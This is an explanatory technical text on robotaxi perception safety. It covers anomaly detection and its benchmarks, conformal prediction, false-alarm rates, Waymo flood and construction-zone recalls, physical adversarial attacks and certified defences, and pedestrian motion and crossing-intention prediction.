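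Familiar things can also appear in an unfamiliar combination. Waymo recalled software in July 2026 because its cars might enter motorway construction zones and drive through them at speed. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the company says the software may have failed to recognise the zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Cones, barriers and lorries are familiar to Waymo's cars, so their arrangement may have caused the trouble, although the filing does not establish this. An alarm that checks objects one at a time would not detect an unusual arrangement of familiar objects.

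### Ways to raise an alarm

A deep ensemble consists of several networks that engineers train from different random starting points. Their disagreement helps to separate two kinds of uncertainty. If two networks both give a shape a 50 per cent chance of being a pedestrian and 50 per cent of being a cyclist, the image itself is probably ambiguous. If one is certain of "pedestrian" and the other of "cyclist", the average is the same, but the training data has evidently not settled the question. Engineers measure the difference with entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p:

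disagreement = H(average prediction) − average of each network's H

This gives 1 − 1 = 0 bits for the ambiguous image and 1 − 0 = 1 bit for the conflicting networks. However, five networks take about five times as much computing as one, and networks trained on similar data can make the same mistake. For example, all five of Vassilev and colleagues' detectors missed a partly hidden stop sign.

Another approach measures how far an object lies from the training examples in the network's internal features, the numbers it calculates before choosing a label. The Mahalanobis distance D scales each feature by its normal spread. If the features are uncorrelated,

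D² = Σ ((xₖ − μₖ) / σₖ)²

where x is the new object's value, μ the class average and σ the standard deviation. An object one standard deviation from the average pedestrian on one feature and five on another has a D of √26, or about 5.1, which is suspicious. But the network chose its features to tell known classes apart. If it separates pedestrians from cars mainly by their upright shape, a rolled carpet standing on end may land among the pedestrians.

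Anomaly segmentation scores every pixel by how unusual it looks, so the car can locate the problem as well as detect it. Developers often train the network by pasting objects from other photo collections into street scenes and teaching it to flag them, a technique called outlier exposure. The network may then learn to detect the edges left by pasting, which real objects don't have.

Vision-language models learn from captioned pictures instead of a fixed list of labels. CLIP, a widely used one, converts images and phrases into strings of numbers, so that the numbers for a picture of a sofa are close to those for the word "sofa". An open-vocabulary detector that uses such a model can search for "furniture on the road" without labelled examples. This makes the list of classes much longer and easier to extend, but somebody still has to choose the phrases, and the model's training data has gaps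 too.

Class-free detection finds obstacles without identifying them. Occupancy software divides the space around the car into small cells and estimates whether each is empty. A sofa in the road fills some of these cells, and the planner steers round them whatever they contain. This is the most direct safeguard for solid objects, and lidar suits it well. Smoke and water are harder to handle because dense smoke returns laser echoes and can fill cells that a car could safely drive through, while calm floodwater is as flat as the road and leaves the cells above it empty. Occupancy alone also cannot distinguish a plastic bag from a concrete block.

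### What the road-anomaly benchmarks show

*SegmentMeIfYouCan* (2021) introduced two tests. In the anomaly track, an anomaly is anything that fits none of the 19 classes in Cityscapes, a standard set of street images. The obstacle track tests only whether a system can tell which parts of the road are drivable. Fishyscapes, an older benchmark, includes images of real objects lost on roads.

Early methods for detecting unfamiliar objects did badly on these tests. *SegmentMeIfYouCan*'s F1* score is based on whole objects found and false detections, and a perfect score is 100. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) reports that softmax confidence and Mahalanobis distance both score below 15 on the anomaly track and below 12 on the obstacle track. The paper's method adds language to an existing anomaly detector and gains 6.4 points of average precision on anomalies.

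By July 2026, *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) had reported an average precision of 92.83 out of 100 on the anomaly track, without retraining. On Fishyscapes' lost objects, its method had a higher average precision than every method that used outlier exposure, but one of those methods did best on the obstacle track.

The paper also gives a false-positive rate of 2.89 per cent on the anomaly track. This is the share of normal pixels the method flags when its threshold is low enough to catch 95 per cent of the anomalous ones. At the same rate, the method would flag about 60,000 normal pixels in an image of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, roughly the area 40 adults would cover in the image at a distance of 40 metres.

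Pixel scores can also hide missed objects. If an image contains a strange vehicle of 50,000 pixels and a box of 500, a method that finds only the vehicle still catches 99 per cent of the anomalous pixels. *OoDIS* (2024) therefore labels each object separately. Its test sets hold 100 images from the anomaly track, 412 from the obstacle track and 275 from Fishyscapes, which is very few for judging rare failures. *Perception Datasets for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2023) describes the obstacle images as daytime scenes in clear weather from Germany and Switzerland. *SAFe* (2026) uses a newer and larger benchmark, ISSU, which also tests methods on data from a different source than their training images. That is closer to what a robotaxi faces. But a company's detector recognises many more than 19 classes, so we can't tell from these scores how often its cars would miss something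 new.

### What conformal prediction guarantees

Each of these methods produces a score, and engineers have to choose a threshold for it. Conformal prediction derives the threshold from data. Suppose engineers set aside 999 labelled objects that the network never trained on. For each object, they calculate a score of 1 minus the probability the network gave to the correct label, so a high score means a bad prediction. To allow 5 per cent errors, they sort the scores and use the 950th smallest as the threshold, because (999 + 1) × 0.95 = 950.

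Suppose that score is 0.83. For each new object, the software then reports every label with a probability of at least 0.17. A detector gave the person pushing a bicycle 0.45 for "pedestrian", 0.40 for "cyclist" and 0.15 for "nothing there". The software now reports the set {pedestrian, cyclist}, and the planner can prepare for both.

The proof starts by adding the new object's score to the 999 others. If all 1,000 scores are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change their joint probability, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000. It therefore has a 95% chance of being among the 950 smallest, in which case the set contains the correct label. The proof holds for any network, though a bad one will produce long and useless sets.

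The guarantee is an average over many sets of calibration examples and new objects. With a single set of 999, the true coverage will typically be within about 1.4 percentage points of 95 per cent. Like average recall, the guarantee can also hold while results are much worse for a small group such as wheelchair users. A 5 per cent error rate is a very loose target for a car, but a rate of one in 100 million would require at least 99,999,999 calibration examples.

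The greater difficulty is that the guarantee depends on exchangeability. If the calibration examples come from clear days and the car drives into smoke, the new scores may be much higher than the old ones, and the 95 per cent guarantee no longer holds. Engineers can reweight the examples if they know how conditions have changed, but in an open environment they often don't. The guarantee also fails for the sofa, because its correct label is not on the list and so no set can contain it.

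Engineers can apply the same procedure to an anomaly score so that, on average, the alarm goes off in at most 5 per cent of familiar scenes. This limit on false alarms again holds only under exchangeability, and the procedure does not guarantee what share of strange objects the alarm will catch.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a car checks the road once a second for ten hours a day, and an unfamiliar hazard that requires a stop appears in one check in 100,000. An alarm catches 95 per cent of these hazards but also goes off wrongly in 0.1 per cent of ordinary checks. In 100,000 checks, the car would get about one real alarm and 100 false ones, so fewer than 1 per cent of its alarms would be real. If it stopped for every alarm, it would make about 36 needless stops a day, and a fleet of 3,000 cars would make more than 100,000 a day.

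Waiting for three alarms in a row before braking would nearly eliminate false alarms if each alarm were independent of the others. But a steaming manhole may set off every check until the car has passed it, and the wait delays braking for a real hazard by two seconds.

Needless stops also hurt people. A TechCrunch investigation cited in Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* found, from incomplete workplace safety data, that Waymo and Zoox test drivers suffered dozens of injuries in 2025. The most common cause was sudden braking, often for debris that was not there. NHTSA investigated collisions that followed unnecessary hard braking by Zoox cars, and closed the inquiry after Zoox updated its software in November 2024. Pavlitska and colleagues rate false obstacles as a hazard after which a driver may be able to regain control, but a robotaxi has no driver to do so.

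The car should not ignore an alarm just because most alarms are false. If 1 per cent of alarms are real, stopping is worthwhile whenever a collision would be more than about 100 times as bad as a needless stop. That is plausible if the strange shape could be a person, but much less so if it is probably a plastic bag.

### Slow down, stop or ask

Slowing down has little downside, so the car can do it even when an alarm may be false. Cutting the speed from 50 to 30 km/h shortens the stopping distance from about 21 metres to 9. It also gives the sensors a better view before the car has to choose a manoeuvre.

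On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that might be too deep to cross and drove in at reduced speed, according to the company's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The water swept the car into a creek in San Antonio, according to SFist's *Glitch Allows Waymos to Enter Flooded Roads, Prompting Probe, Voluntary Recall* (2026). Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. The software had detected the danger but responded wrongly by only slowing down, so better anomaly detection would not have saved the car. SFist suspects that Waymo had overcorrected for earlier cars that stopped in traffic for small puddles, but offers no evidence from the company.

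Stopping before the water would have been safer, though it matters where a car stops. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) describes a Waymo car that halted in a flooded crosswalk during heavy rain on 18 November 2026, forcing other traffic to drive round it. In Atlanta in May, another got stuck in a flooded car park while trying to pull over for safety. In AJC's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026), its passenger says the car later drove into a flooded road at normal speed, then took the deeper of two lanes under a bridge.

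Remote staff can sometimes help when the software is stuck, and they twice reversed the Atlanta car out of trouble. But they can make mistakes, as when an agent wrongly told a Waymo car in Austin that a school bus had no active signals. Help can also be slow. In San Francisco, staff needed half an hour to move one passenger's car out of a flooded junction, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026).

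Unusual events also tend to affect many cars at once. During a power cut in December 2025, Waymo cars at dead traffic lights sent more requests for confirmation than the remote staff could handle, SFist reports. If 500 cars each need three minutes of help and 25 agents are on duty, the last car waits about an hour. A car therefore needs a safe response that does not depend on a quick reply.

Companies can also keep cars away from the hazard. As an interim remedy for the flood recall, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to exclude riskier roads and times while engineers worked on a final one. The Atlanta car got stuck after these limits were in place, and Waymo said the flooding had begun before the official flash flood advisory. *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Waymo suspended its Bay Area service on 23 November, before the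 next storms arrived. Weather forecasts don't cover burst water mains, and Waymo did not answer when AJC asked how its cars would respond to one.

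## Can perception be deceived on purpose, and can resistance be proved?

A sofa falls off a lorry by accident, but people can also confuse a car deliberately. An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered to make a neural network give a wrong answer, sometimes so slightly that a human would not notice. In the standard formulation, the attacker looks for the altered image x′ that is closest to the original x but gets a different label:

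minimise ‖x − x′‖ subject to label(x′) ≠ label(x)

Very small changes can deceive a network because an image contains so many numbers. Suppose a network multiplies each of the 150,528 colour values in a small image (224 × 224 pixels, three colours) by a weight of plus or minus 0.05 and adds up the results. Raising or lowering each value at random by a thousandth shifts the total by about 0.02, because most of the changes cancel out. If each value is instead changed in the direction that lowers the total, the total falls by about 7.5. Real networks are more complicated, but many have a similar weakness.

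### What an attacker can alter

An attacker on the pavement cannot edit the car's image files, so they have to alter something that the sensors measure. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"), reviewed 48 studies of such attacks. The attackers used printed patterns such as stickers, specially shaped or reflective objects, and signals such as laser light, radio waves and sound. Hiding attacks make the detector miss a real object, appearing attacks make it detect an object that isn't there, and other attacks shift the lane lines that the software detects.

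Of the studies, 17 attacked cameras, 17 lidar, 7 radar and 7 a combination of sensors. Most tested their attacks only on recorded data or in simulation. Many also assumed that the attacker knew the internal details of the target network, which an outsider rarely does. Attacks without that knowledge, called black-box attacks, were mostly limited to cameras.

Pavlitska and colleagues assign a high risk to stickers that make a network mistake a vehicle for empty road. They rate the feasibility as medium because the attacker has to get close to the vehicle. But someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign could also cover or remove the sign, so stickers are mainly useful for deceiving a car without people nearby noticing anything odd.

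### Fooling a detector and fooling a car

Most attack studies report how often the detector fails on single images. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, also measured how a simulated car responded. They filmed altered stop signs on a real road, measured how often each detector found them, and fed those rates into a simulation that included tracking, planning and control. The most effective attack had a success rate of 71.2 per cent against the detector. But the car did not cross a stop line in any run at 25, 30 or 35 mph, because the tracker had always picked up the sign before the car came within braking distance.

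The 71.2 per cent figure makes the attack look stronger than it was. It is an average over nine distance bands out to 45 metres, and the detector, an old one, found no signs beyond 20 metres, even unaltered ones. By the same calculation, an unaltered sign has an "attack success rate" of 66.4 per cent.

However, the simulation also made the car's task easier by dropping detections at random. If a detector misses a sign in 60 per cent of frames independently, it will miss ten in a row only 0.6 per cent of the time. Real misses tend to cluster, which leaves a tracker with longer gaps between detections. When Wang and colleagues redesigned the attacks to take account of the whole car, the violation rate rose by around 70 per cent (presumably percentage points, since it started at zero). Tracking was therefore much less effective against attacks designed to account for it.

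Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), from the same laboratory, later tested production cars in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) had already claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-recognition system. The 2024 team tried three published attacks meant to hide signs from detection on four car models from 2023 and 2024, using patterns designed on publicly available detectors. The cars use sign recognition to assist the driver, and the team counted an attack as successful if the dashboard failed to show the sign.

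Of 30 combinations of attack, detector, car and sign type, 28 had no effect. The other two worked in all three attempts, both against the same car's stop-sign recognition. The overall success rate was 6.67 per cent, compared with an average of 51.6 per cent in the original papers for attacks transferred between detectors. The tests took place in sunshine at 5 mph, so they don't show how the cars would respond at road speed or in poor light.

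Three of the four cars kept a sign in memory for at least a minute after it had disappeared, and dropped it only after driving past the place where it had stood. This memory makes hiding attacks harder and appearing attacks easier. If a car has ten independent chances to detect a sign, an attack that hides the sign with 90 per cent probability on each chance succeeds on all ten only 35 per cent of the time. An attack that creates a phantom sign with 10 per cent probability on each chance succeeds at least once 65 per cent of the time.

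Memory cannot fully explain the results, though, because the car that the attacks fooled had this kind of memory and the car that resisted every attack did not. Memory would also help less with pedestrians than with signs, because pedestrians move and their remembered positions soon go out of date.

A changing viewpoint also makes attacks harder. With the camera described earlier, a 30-centimetre sticker is 12 pixels wide at 40 metres and 50 pixels wide at 10 metres. The pattern has to work at both sizes, and from different angles, for as long as the car is deciding what to do. *Dynamic Deception* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026) tested this with patterned clothing meant to make a simulated car detect a stop sign. One pedestrian wearing it never stopped the car in ten runs, and neither did two pedestrians standing still. Two pedestrians who walked along with the car, and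 so stayed in view longer, stopped it completely in up to half the runs.

Some attacks have changed a vehicle's course. In *Beyond Crash* (2026), an attack from another vehicle diverted end-to-end driving software to a destination the attacker chose on 34 of 39 simulated pairs of routes. The paper also demonstrates the attack on a physical platform. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier work in which patterns on the road surface made lane-centring software steer the car out of its lane before a driver could react. Lane centring is a driver-assistance feature, and *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025) points out that studies of such features have largely overlooked the driver, automatic emergency braking and lane departure warnings.

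An error that gets past the tracker can be dangerous. In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026) ran 18,356 simulated crossings of a junction without traffic lights. In 9,661 of them, they inserted errors directly into the information that reached the planner. Missed objects, phantom objects, blind regions, errors in direction and delays all significantly increased the odds of a collision with another vehicle.

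### Lidar and fused systems

Lasers can add false points to a lidar's point cloud or remove real ones. For *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) built equipment that tracks a moving car and can attack its lidar from 110 metres away. They report that their removal attack succeeded at least 96 per cent of the time against a car travelling at 60 km/h, until the car was 20 metres from the hidden object, which is about the distance it needs to stop even if it brakes hard at once. For safety, they tested the removal attack on a vehicle running Autoware, an open-source driving system, at 5 km/h on a private road. The high-speed result therefore shows that an attacker can control the sensor data, but not how often a complete robotaxi would crash.

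Nobody knows how well current lidar detectors withstand such attacks. *ATLAS* (Zhang, Panse and colleagues, 2026) reports that previous work focused on early detectors, and offers the first large benchmark that simulates added and removed points across real driving sequences.

Even if a lidar attack succeeds, the car's other sensors may prevent a collision. *SoK* (2025), a separate review, traces how removing lidar points can lead to a collision. The attack has to be nearly continuous, and the fusion software has to give lidar more weight than the other sensors. If a camera still detects the pedestrian and the software acts on it, the car can brake.

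Each rule for settling disagreements between sensors has its own weakness. If the software requires a camera and a lidar to agree, an attacker can hide a pedestrian by fooling either one. If it accepts a detection from either, an attacker can create a phantom by fooling just one. A majority vote among camera, lidar and radar withstands either kind of attack on one sensor, but fails if the attacker fools two. Khan and colleagues cite objects that interfered with all three sensor types at once, and demonstrated a combined infrared and lidar attack in simulation. Only 16 of the 48 studies they reviewed proposed defences designed for several sensors.

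*Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that adding sensors of the same type helps little, because an attack designed for one is likely to work on the rest. *From bits to atoms* (2026) lists further defences that do not depend on recognising a particular attack, such as comparing detections with the map and earlier frames, and switching to a safe mode when confidence is low.

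### How randomised smoothing proves resistance

Researchers have repeatedly published defences against known attacks, only for others to defeat them with new attacks. Certified defences are meant to end this cycle with a proof that no change to the input below a certain size can alter the network's output.

The most widely used method is randomised smoothing. The software makes many copies of an image and adds independent Gaussian noise, with standard deviation σ, to every colour value. It classifies each copy and returns the most common label. From the vote count, it also calculates p, a lower confidence bound on the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label. The label is then guaranteed against every change smaller than

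R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse normal function, which converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. If σ is 0.25 and p is 0.99, then Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.326 and R is 0.25 × 2.326, or about 0.58. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give a more general form that also uses q, an upper bound on the probability of the second most common label:

R = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q))

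The two formulas agree in the worst case, where the second label gets all the remaining probability and q = 1 − p.

The proof considers every classifier that could have produced the same p. When an attacker shifts the image by a distance r, the centre of the noise shifts with it. The classifier that loses votes fastest has a flat boundary at right angles to the shift, and even that one keeps a vote share of

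Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r / σ)

In the example, the original label keeps a share of at least Φ(1.326), or 91 per cent, after a shift of 0.25. This minimum falls to one half when r reaches 0.58, so the original label still has a majority at any smaller distance. The proof requires no assumptions about the network, so it applies to any classifier.

A higher p requires more copies. The table gives the smallest number of copies that can establish each bound with σ = 0.25 and 99.9 per cent confidence. This number is enough only if every copy gets the same label.

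| Lower bound p | Radius R | Fewest copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.32 | 66 |
| 0.99 | 0.58 | 688 |
| 0.999 | 0.77 | 6,905 |
| 0.9999 | 0.93 | 69,075 |

The method typically uses tens or hundreds of thousands of copies, according to *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025). If the network needs a millisecond per copy, 100,000 copies take 100 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 kilometres. Processing copies in parallel reduces the time, but a car has a limited number of processors. *RRISE* (2026) trains a second network to estimate the result in a single pass, and reports nearly the same certified accuracy as full sampling. It calibrates these estimates with conformal prediction, so it has the same weakness in unfamiliar scenes.

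More noise gives a larger radius but makes the image harder to recognise. A σ of 0.25 is about 64 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image, enough to obscure a distant pedestrian in a dark coat. Ordinary classifiers do poorly on noisy images, as *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) explains, so developers train them on images with added noise.

Other methods avoid sampling. Interval bound propagation calculates the range of values that each layer of the network could produce. For example, if a score is 2a − b, with a between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3, the score lies between 0.5 and 1.1. The calculation takes only one pass, but Cullen and colleagues say that it needs too much time and memory to be feasible for complex networks. Methods that limit how fast a network's output can change can be ten times faster than smoothing, but they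 work with fewer network designs and often certify smaller radii.

### Boxes, stickers, rotations and fog

A radius of 0.58 is small. Each colour value runs from 0 to 1, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all these values. Turning a single pixel from black to white has a size of √3, or 1.73, about three times the radius. A change of size 0.58 spread evenly over a 224 × 224 image alters each value by less than half a brightness step. A sticker of 20 × 20 pixels that changes each colour value by 0.5 has a size of 17.3, about 30 times the radius.

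Detectors are harder to certify than classifiers because they output a varying number of boxes, so there is no single label to vote on. Engineers can instead apply the vote to a yes-or-no question about each part of the image, such as whether it contains a person. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) describes an extension that votes on each pixel. For the position of a box, engineers can take the median over the noisy copies. With σ = 0.25, a change of up to 0.25 cannot move the median outside the range between the 16th and 84th percentiles of the original results. If those percentiles put a pedestrian's left edge at pixels 412 and 420, the certified edge stays between them. This works only if the software correctly matches the boxes across all the copies.

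Certificates against stickers rely on a sticker covering only part of the image. One method classifies an image 224 pixels wide by a vote among narrow vertical strips, one starting at each column and wrapping round at the edge. If the strips are 19 pixels wide, a sticker 32 pixels wide can touch at most 32 + 19 − 1 = 50 of them. Suppose "pedestrian" wins by 170 votes to 54. Even if the attacker switches 50 votes, "pedestrian" still wins by 120 to 104. This method reduces accuracy, because each vote uses only a narrow part of the image. It also works poorly for distant people. An adult at 40 metres is about 21 pixels wide and appears in only 39 strips, and the sticker could affect every one.

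For rotations, the software can turn the image by random angles instead of adding noise to the pixels. With a standard deviation of 10 degrees and a p of 0.99, the same formula gives a radius of about 23 degrees. Rotating a digital image means recalculating its pixels, which introduces small errors that the proof must also allow for. Fog can be treated similarly if a formula describes it with one number, such as visibility. The certificate then covers only the fog that the formula describes, and the formula may leave out droplets on the lens or headlight glare.

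*Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles* describes certified defences as less practical for real-time driving because they often need a lot of computation and protect only against specific attacks. Cullen and colleagues note that most research tests these defences on standard image collections of digits and everyday objects. Good results on those images may not carry over to streets.

### What "certified" means

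A certificate guarantees that a label will not change, whether or not the label is right. Cullen and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that gives every image the same label with a probability of 0.75. Every image gets a certificate, but the classifier is useless. If a network labels a crawling pedestrian "background" in 99 per cent of noisy copies, the formula certifies that mistake with a radius of 0.58.

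Each certificate also applies to only one image, so the next frame needs a new one. Certificates from one junction prove nothing about another, where the people, buildings and light differ by far more than any certified radius. They also don't cover the tracker, the planner or a pedestrian hidden behind a van. Cullen and colleagues worry that the word "guarantee" will lead companies to neglect other protections, a result they call "security theater".

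They also acknowledge the reply that partial protection is still an improvement. If the label is correct and the certificate is valid, no attack within the radius can change that label, including attacks nobody has invented yet. Testing against known attacks cannot establish this. But ordinary pixel certificates mostly rule out failures caused by changes too faint for anyone to produce reliably with a printed pattern on a street. Sticker certificates are more relevant to cars because they cover an attack a passer-by could carry out, and engineers can state the limit as the sticker's size in the image.

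## How well can a car predict what a pedestrian or cyclist will do?

Even a detector that never missed anybody would show only where the man at the zebra crossing is now. The robotaxi, 40 metres away and travelling at 50 km/h, will reach the crossing in just under three seconds. In that time he could walk four metres, far enough to be in front of it, so the software has to predict what he will do.

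Researchers divide predicting what a pedestrian or cyclist will do into two tasks. Trajectory prediction estimates the person's position at each moment over the next few seconds. Intention prediction answers a yes-or-no question, usually whether the person will start crossing within a set time. The name "intention prediction" is slightly misleading, because the standard tests score what people did rather than what they intended. Someone who intends to cross may wait because the car isn't slowing down, and the test then counts that person as not crossing.

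### Cues and models

A pedestrian's distance from the kerb and walking speed are the most basic cues. The direction their body faces suggests where they could go next. Their head may show whether they have looked at the car, but someone who has looked may either wait or go. Gestures can be just as ambiguous, since a raised hand may mean "stop" or "after you". A red pedestrian signal makes crossing less likely but doesn't rule it out, and when one person in a group steps out, others often follow.

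The simplest model, constant velocity, assumes that a pedestrian will keep the speed and direction measured between his last two positions. If he moved 0.56 metres in 0.4 seconds, the model places him 6.7 metres further on after 4.8 seconds. Recurrent neural networks instead process his past positions in order and keep a running summary. Graph networks represent people, vehicles and parts of the road as linked points, so the forecast for one person can depend on the others. Transformers compare all parts of the input directly, and many current ones output several possible paths, each with a probability. *Decoding Pedestrian Crossing Intention from Egocentric Vision via Vision Language Models* (2026) lists vision-language models as the newest family. Researchers typically give these models camera images and a written question.

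*TrajFusionNet+* (Landry and Akhloufi, 2026) combines several of these ideas. One transformer predicts the pedestrian's track for the next two seconds. Another part of the model processes camera images with the past and predicted positions drawn on them. A graph records the distance and angle from the pedestrian to nearby people, vehicles, road and pavement. The calculation takes about 0.2 seconds on a consumer graphics card, not counting detection and tracking.

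### How a wrong forecast can get a good score

Average displacement error (ADE) is the mean distance between the predicted and actual positions over the whole forecast. Final displacement error (FDE) is the distance between them at the end of the forecast. Suppose the man crosses at 1 metre per second and a model produces two forecasts. All figures are in metres, and positions are distances into the road from the kerb.

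| | After 1 s | After 2 s | After 3 s | ADE | FDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happens | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | | |
| Forecast A: he waits (90%) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Forecast B: he crosses (10%) | 1.1 | 2.2 | 3.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

Most benchmarks let a model submit k forecasts and score only the one closest to what happened. Here k is 2, and the model gets an excellent 0.2 and 0.3 metres. Yet it gave 90 per cent of its probability to a forecast that was 3 metres out, and a planner that relied on that forecast would have kept driving. *LANet* (2025) describes a correction that adds (1 − p)² to the final error, where p is the probability the model gave to the closest forecast. Here p is 0.1, so the score worsens from 0.3 to 0.3 + 0.81 = 1.11. If the model had given the closest forecast 90 per cent instead, the score would be 0.31.

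Best-of-k scoring also rewards guessing. In *What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction*, Schöller, Aravantinos and colleagues (2019) rotated the constant-velocity forecast by random angles, with a standard deviation of 25 degrees, and scored only the best of 20 attempts. The average error fell from 0.39 to 0.28 metres, lower than that of two neural networks scored the same way, although the random angles contained no information about the pedestrians.

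### Do neural networks beat a straight line?

When each method made only one forecast, the constant-velocity model also did better than the networks in that study. The test covered 1,950 pedestrians in five places, with forecasts 4.8 seconds ahead, and the best network had an average error of 0.44 metres. Schöller and colleagues found that networks had learned the usual walking directions in their training scenes. At one hotel, where most people walked at right angles to those directions, a simple recurrent network had an average error of 2.91 metres, compared with 0.27 metres for the constant-velocity model.

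Those networks are now old, but a later test had a similar result. Zabolotnii, Muhammad and Muhammad (2024), in *Pedestrian motion prediction evaluation for urban autonomous driving*, replayed more than four hours of sensor recordings from a vehicle in Tartu, Estonia, through a complete driving system. The table gives the average final error in metres after 4.8 seconds.

| Model | One forecast | Best of 5 | Best of 10 |
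|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 2.97 | – | – |
| PECNet | 3.28 | 3.02 | 2.85 |
| SGNet | 3.48 | 2.65 | 2.46 |
| GATraj | 3.59 | 2.01 | 1.56 |
| MUSE-VAE | 5.21 | 3.74 | Too slow to run |

GATraj's single forecast is less accurate than PECNet's or SGNet's, but the best of its ten forecasts is far more accurate than the best of theirs. A developer who chose among the three by the best-of-ten scores in the last column would get the least accurate single forecast. The comparison is a little unfair to PECNet and SGNet because they don't assign probabilities to their forecasts, so the team picked a single one at random. All four networks had also been trained on recordings made elsewhere, such as on university campuses, so the test shows how badly they transferred to a car in Tartu. Training on local data might have reversed the result.

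Larger datasets have since improved the models, but how to score them remains unsettled. Knoche, de Geus and Leibe (2026), in *Towards Metric-Agnostic Trajectory Forecasting*, used Waymo's public benchmark, which has about 487,000 training scenes and requires six predicted paths up to eight seconds ahead. Their network produces a full probability distribution, from which they select six endpoints. When they selected endpoints to minimise distance error, the best of the six had a final error of 1.03 metres, but the model scored only 0.16 out of 1 on a measure that rewards covering different possible outcomes. Selecting for coverage instead, from the same network, raised the error to 1.33 metres and the coverage score to 0.50, the best coverage score in their comparison. These figures average over different kinds of road user, so they don't show how well the network predicts pedestrians.

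Knoche and colleagues also show that a network trained for the closest path can leave out less likely routes. In one scene, a road user was likely to go straight on or turn right and less likely to turn left, but the network placed all six predicted paths along the two likelier routes. This could be dangerous if a planner received six predictions of a man waiting at the kerb and none of him stepping out.

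### Predicting who will cross

Most research on crossing intention uses two public collections of video filmed from cars. JAAD (Joint Attention for Autonomous Driving) has 346 short clips from North America and Europe in varied weather. According to *Adaptive Cross-Modal Fusion with Sparse Attention for Pedestrian Crossing Intention Prediction* (2026), JAAD's labels include the state of traffic signals, how much of each person is hidden and which way they are moving. PIE (Pedestrian Intention Estimation) has about six hours of continuous video from Toronto, all in clear weather, and also records the car's speed.

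In the standard test, a model observes a pedestrian for about half a second and predicts whether they will start crossing one to two seconds later. At the moment of prediction, a car travelling at 50 km/h that would reach the pedestrian just as they step out is 14 to 28 metres away, and it needs about 21 metres to stop. Even a correct prediction may therefore come too late for the car to avoid a collision by braking alone.

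The table compares Landry and Akhloufi's results with those of a trivial rule. The rule's accuracy is based on full-dataset counts from *Assessing Cross-dataset Generalization of Pedestrian Crossing Predictors* by Gesnouin, Pechberti and colleagues (2022), so it only roughly indicates how accurate the rule would be on the test portions.

| | PIE: accuracy | PIE: precision | PIE: recall | JAAD: accuracy | JAAD: precision | JAAD: recall |
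|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer "not crossing" | 72% | – | 0% | 81% | – | 0% |
| Trained on the same dataset | 93% | 86% | 88% | 89% | 65% | 82% |
| Trained on both, without the car's speed | 88% | 81% | 74% | 89% | 70% | 62% |

Both versions of the model are 89 per cent accurate on JAAD, but the first misses 18 of every 100 people who cross and the second misses 38. The likely cause is that the original model had adapted to features peculiar to JAAD. The loss of speed data doesn't explain the gap, because removing speed from the model trained on JAAD alone slightly reduced the misses, to 16 in every 100.

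On PIE, by contrast, removing speed alone cut recall from 88 to 76 per cent, which accounts for most of the fall. The model may partly be detecting the driver's prediction from the car's speed, because a human was driving when PIE was recorded, and drivers slow down for people they expect to cross. A robotaxi cannot get this help, since its speed depends on what its software has already predicted.

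Gesnouin and colleagues tested transfer more severely, by training eleven predictors on one dataset and testing them on the other. All of them did much worse, and some did worse than random guesses that matched the proportion of people who crossed. The team also examined calibration, meaning whether people given an 80 per cent chance of crossing do cross 80 per cent of the time. Calibration matters because a car's planning software has to determine how hard to brake for a 10 per cent risk. After averaging versions trained on different datasets, two methods had nearly the same combined score for precision and recall on JAAD (0.37 and 0.35), but one method's confidence was wrong by 4 percentage points on average and the other's by 19.

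A smaller subset of JAAD contains mostly people who were about to cross, and models have made little progress on it. The most accurate model in *ACIT* (2025) reaches 70 per cent. Always answering "crossing" would be right for 72 per cent of the people in the subset by that paper's counts, or 62 per cent by those of Gesnouin and colleagues. The model is therefore at best modestly better than a fixed answer.

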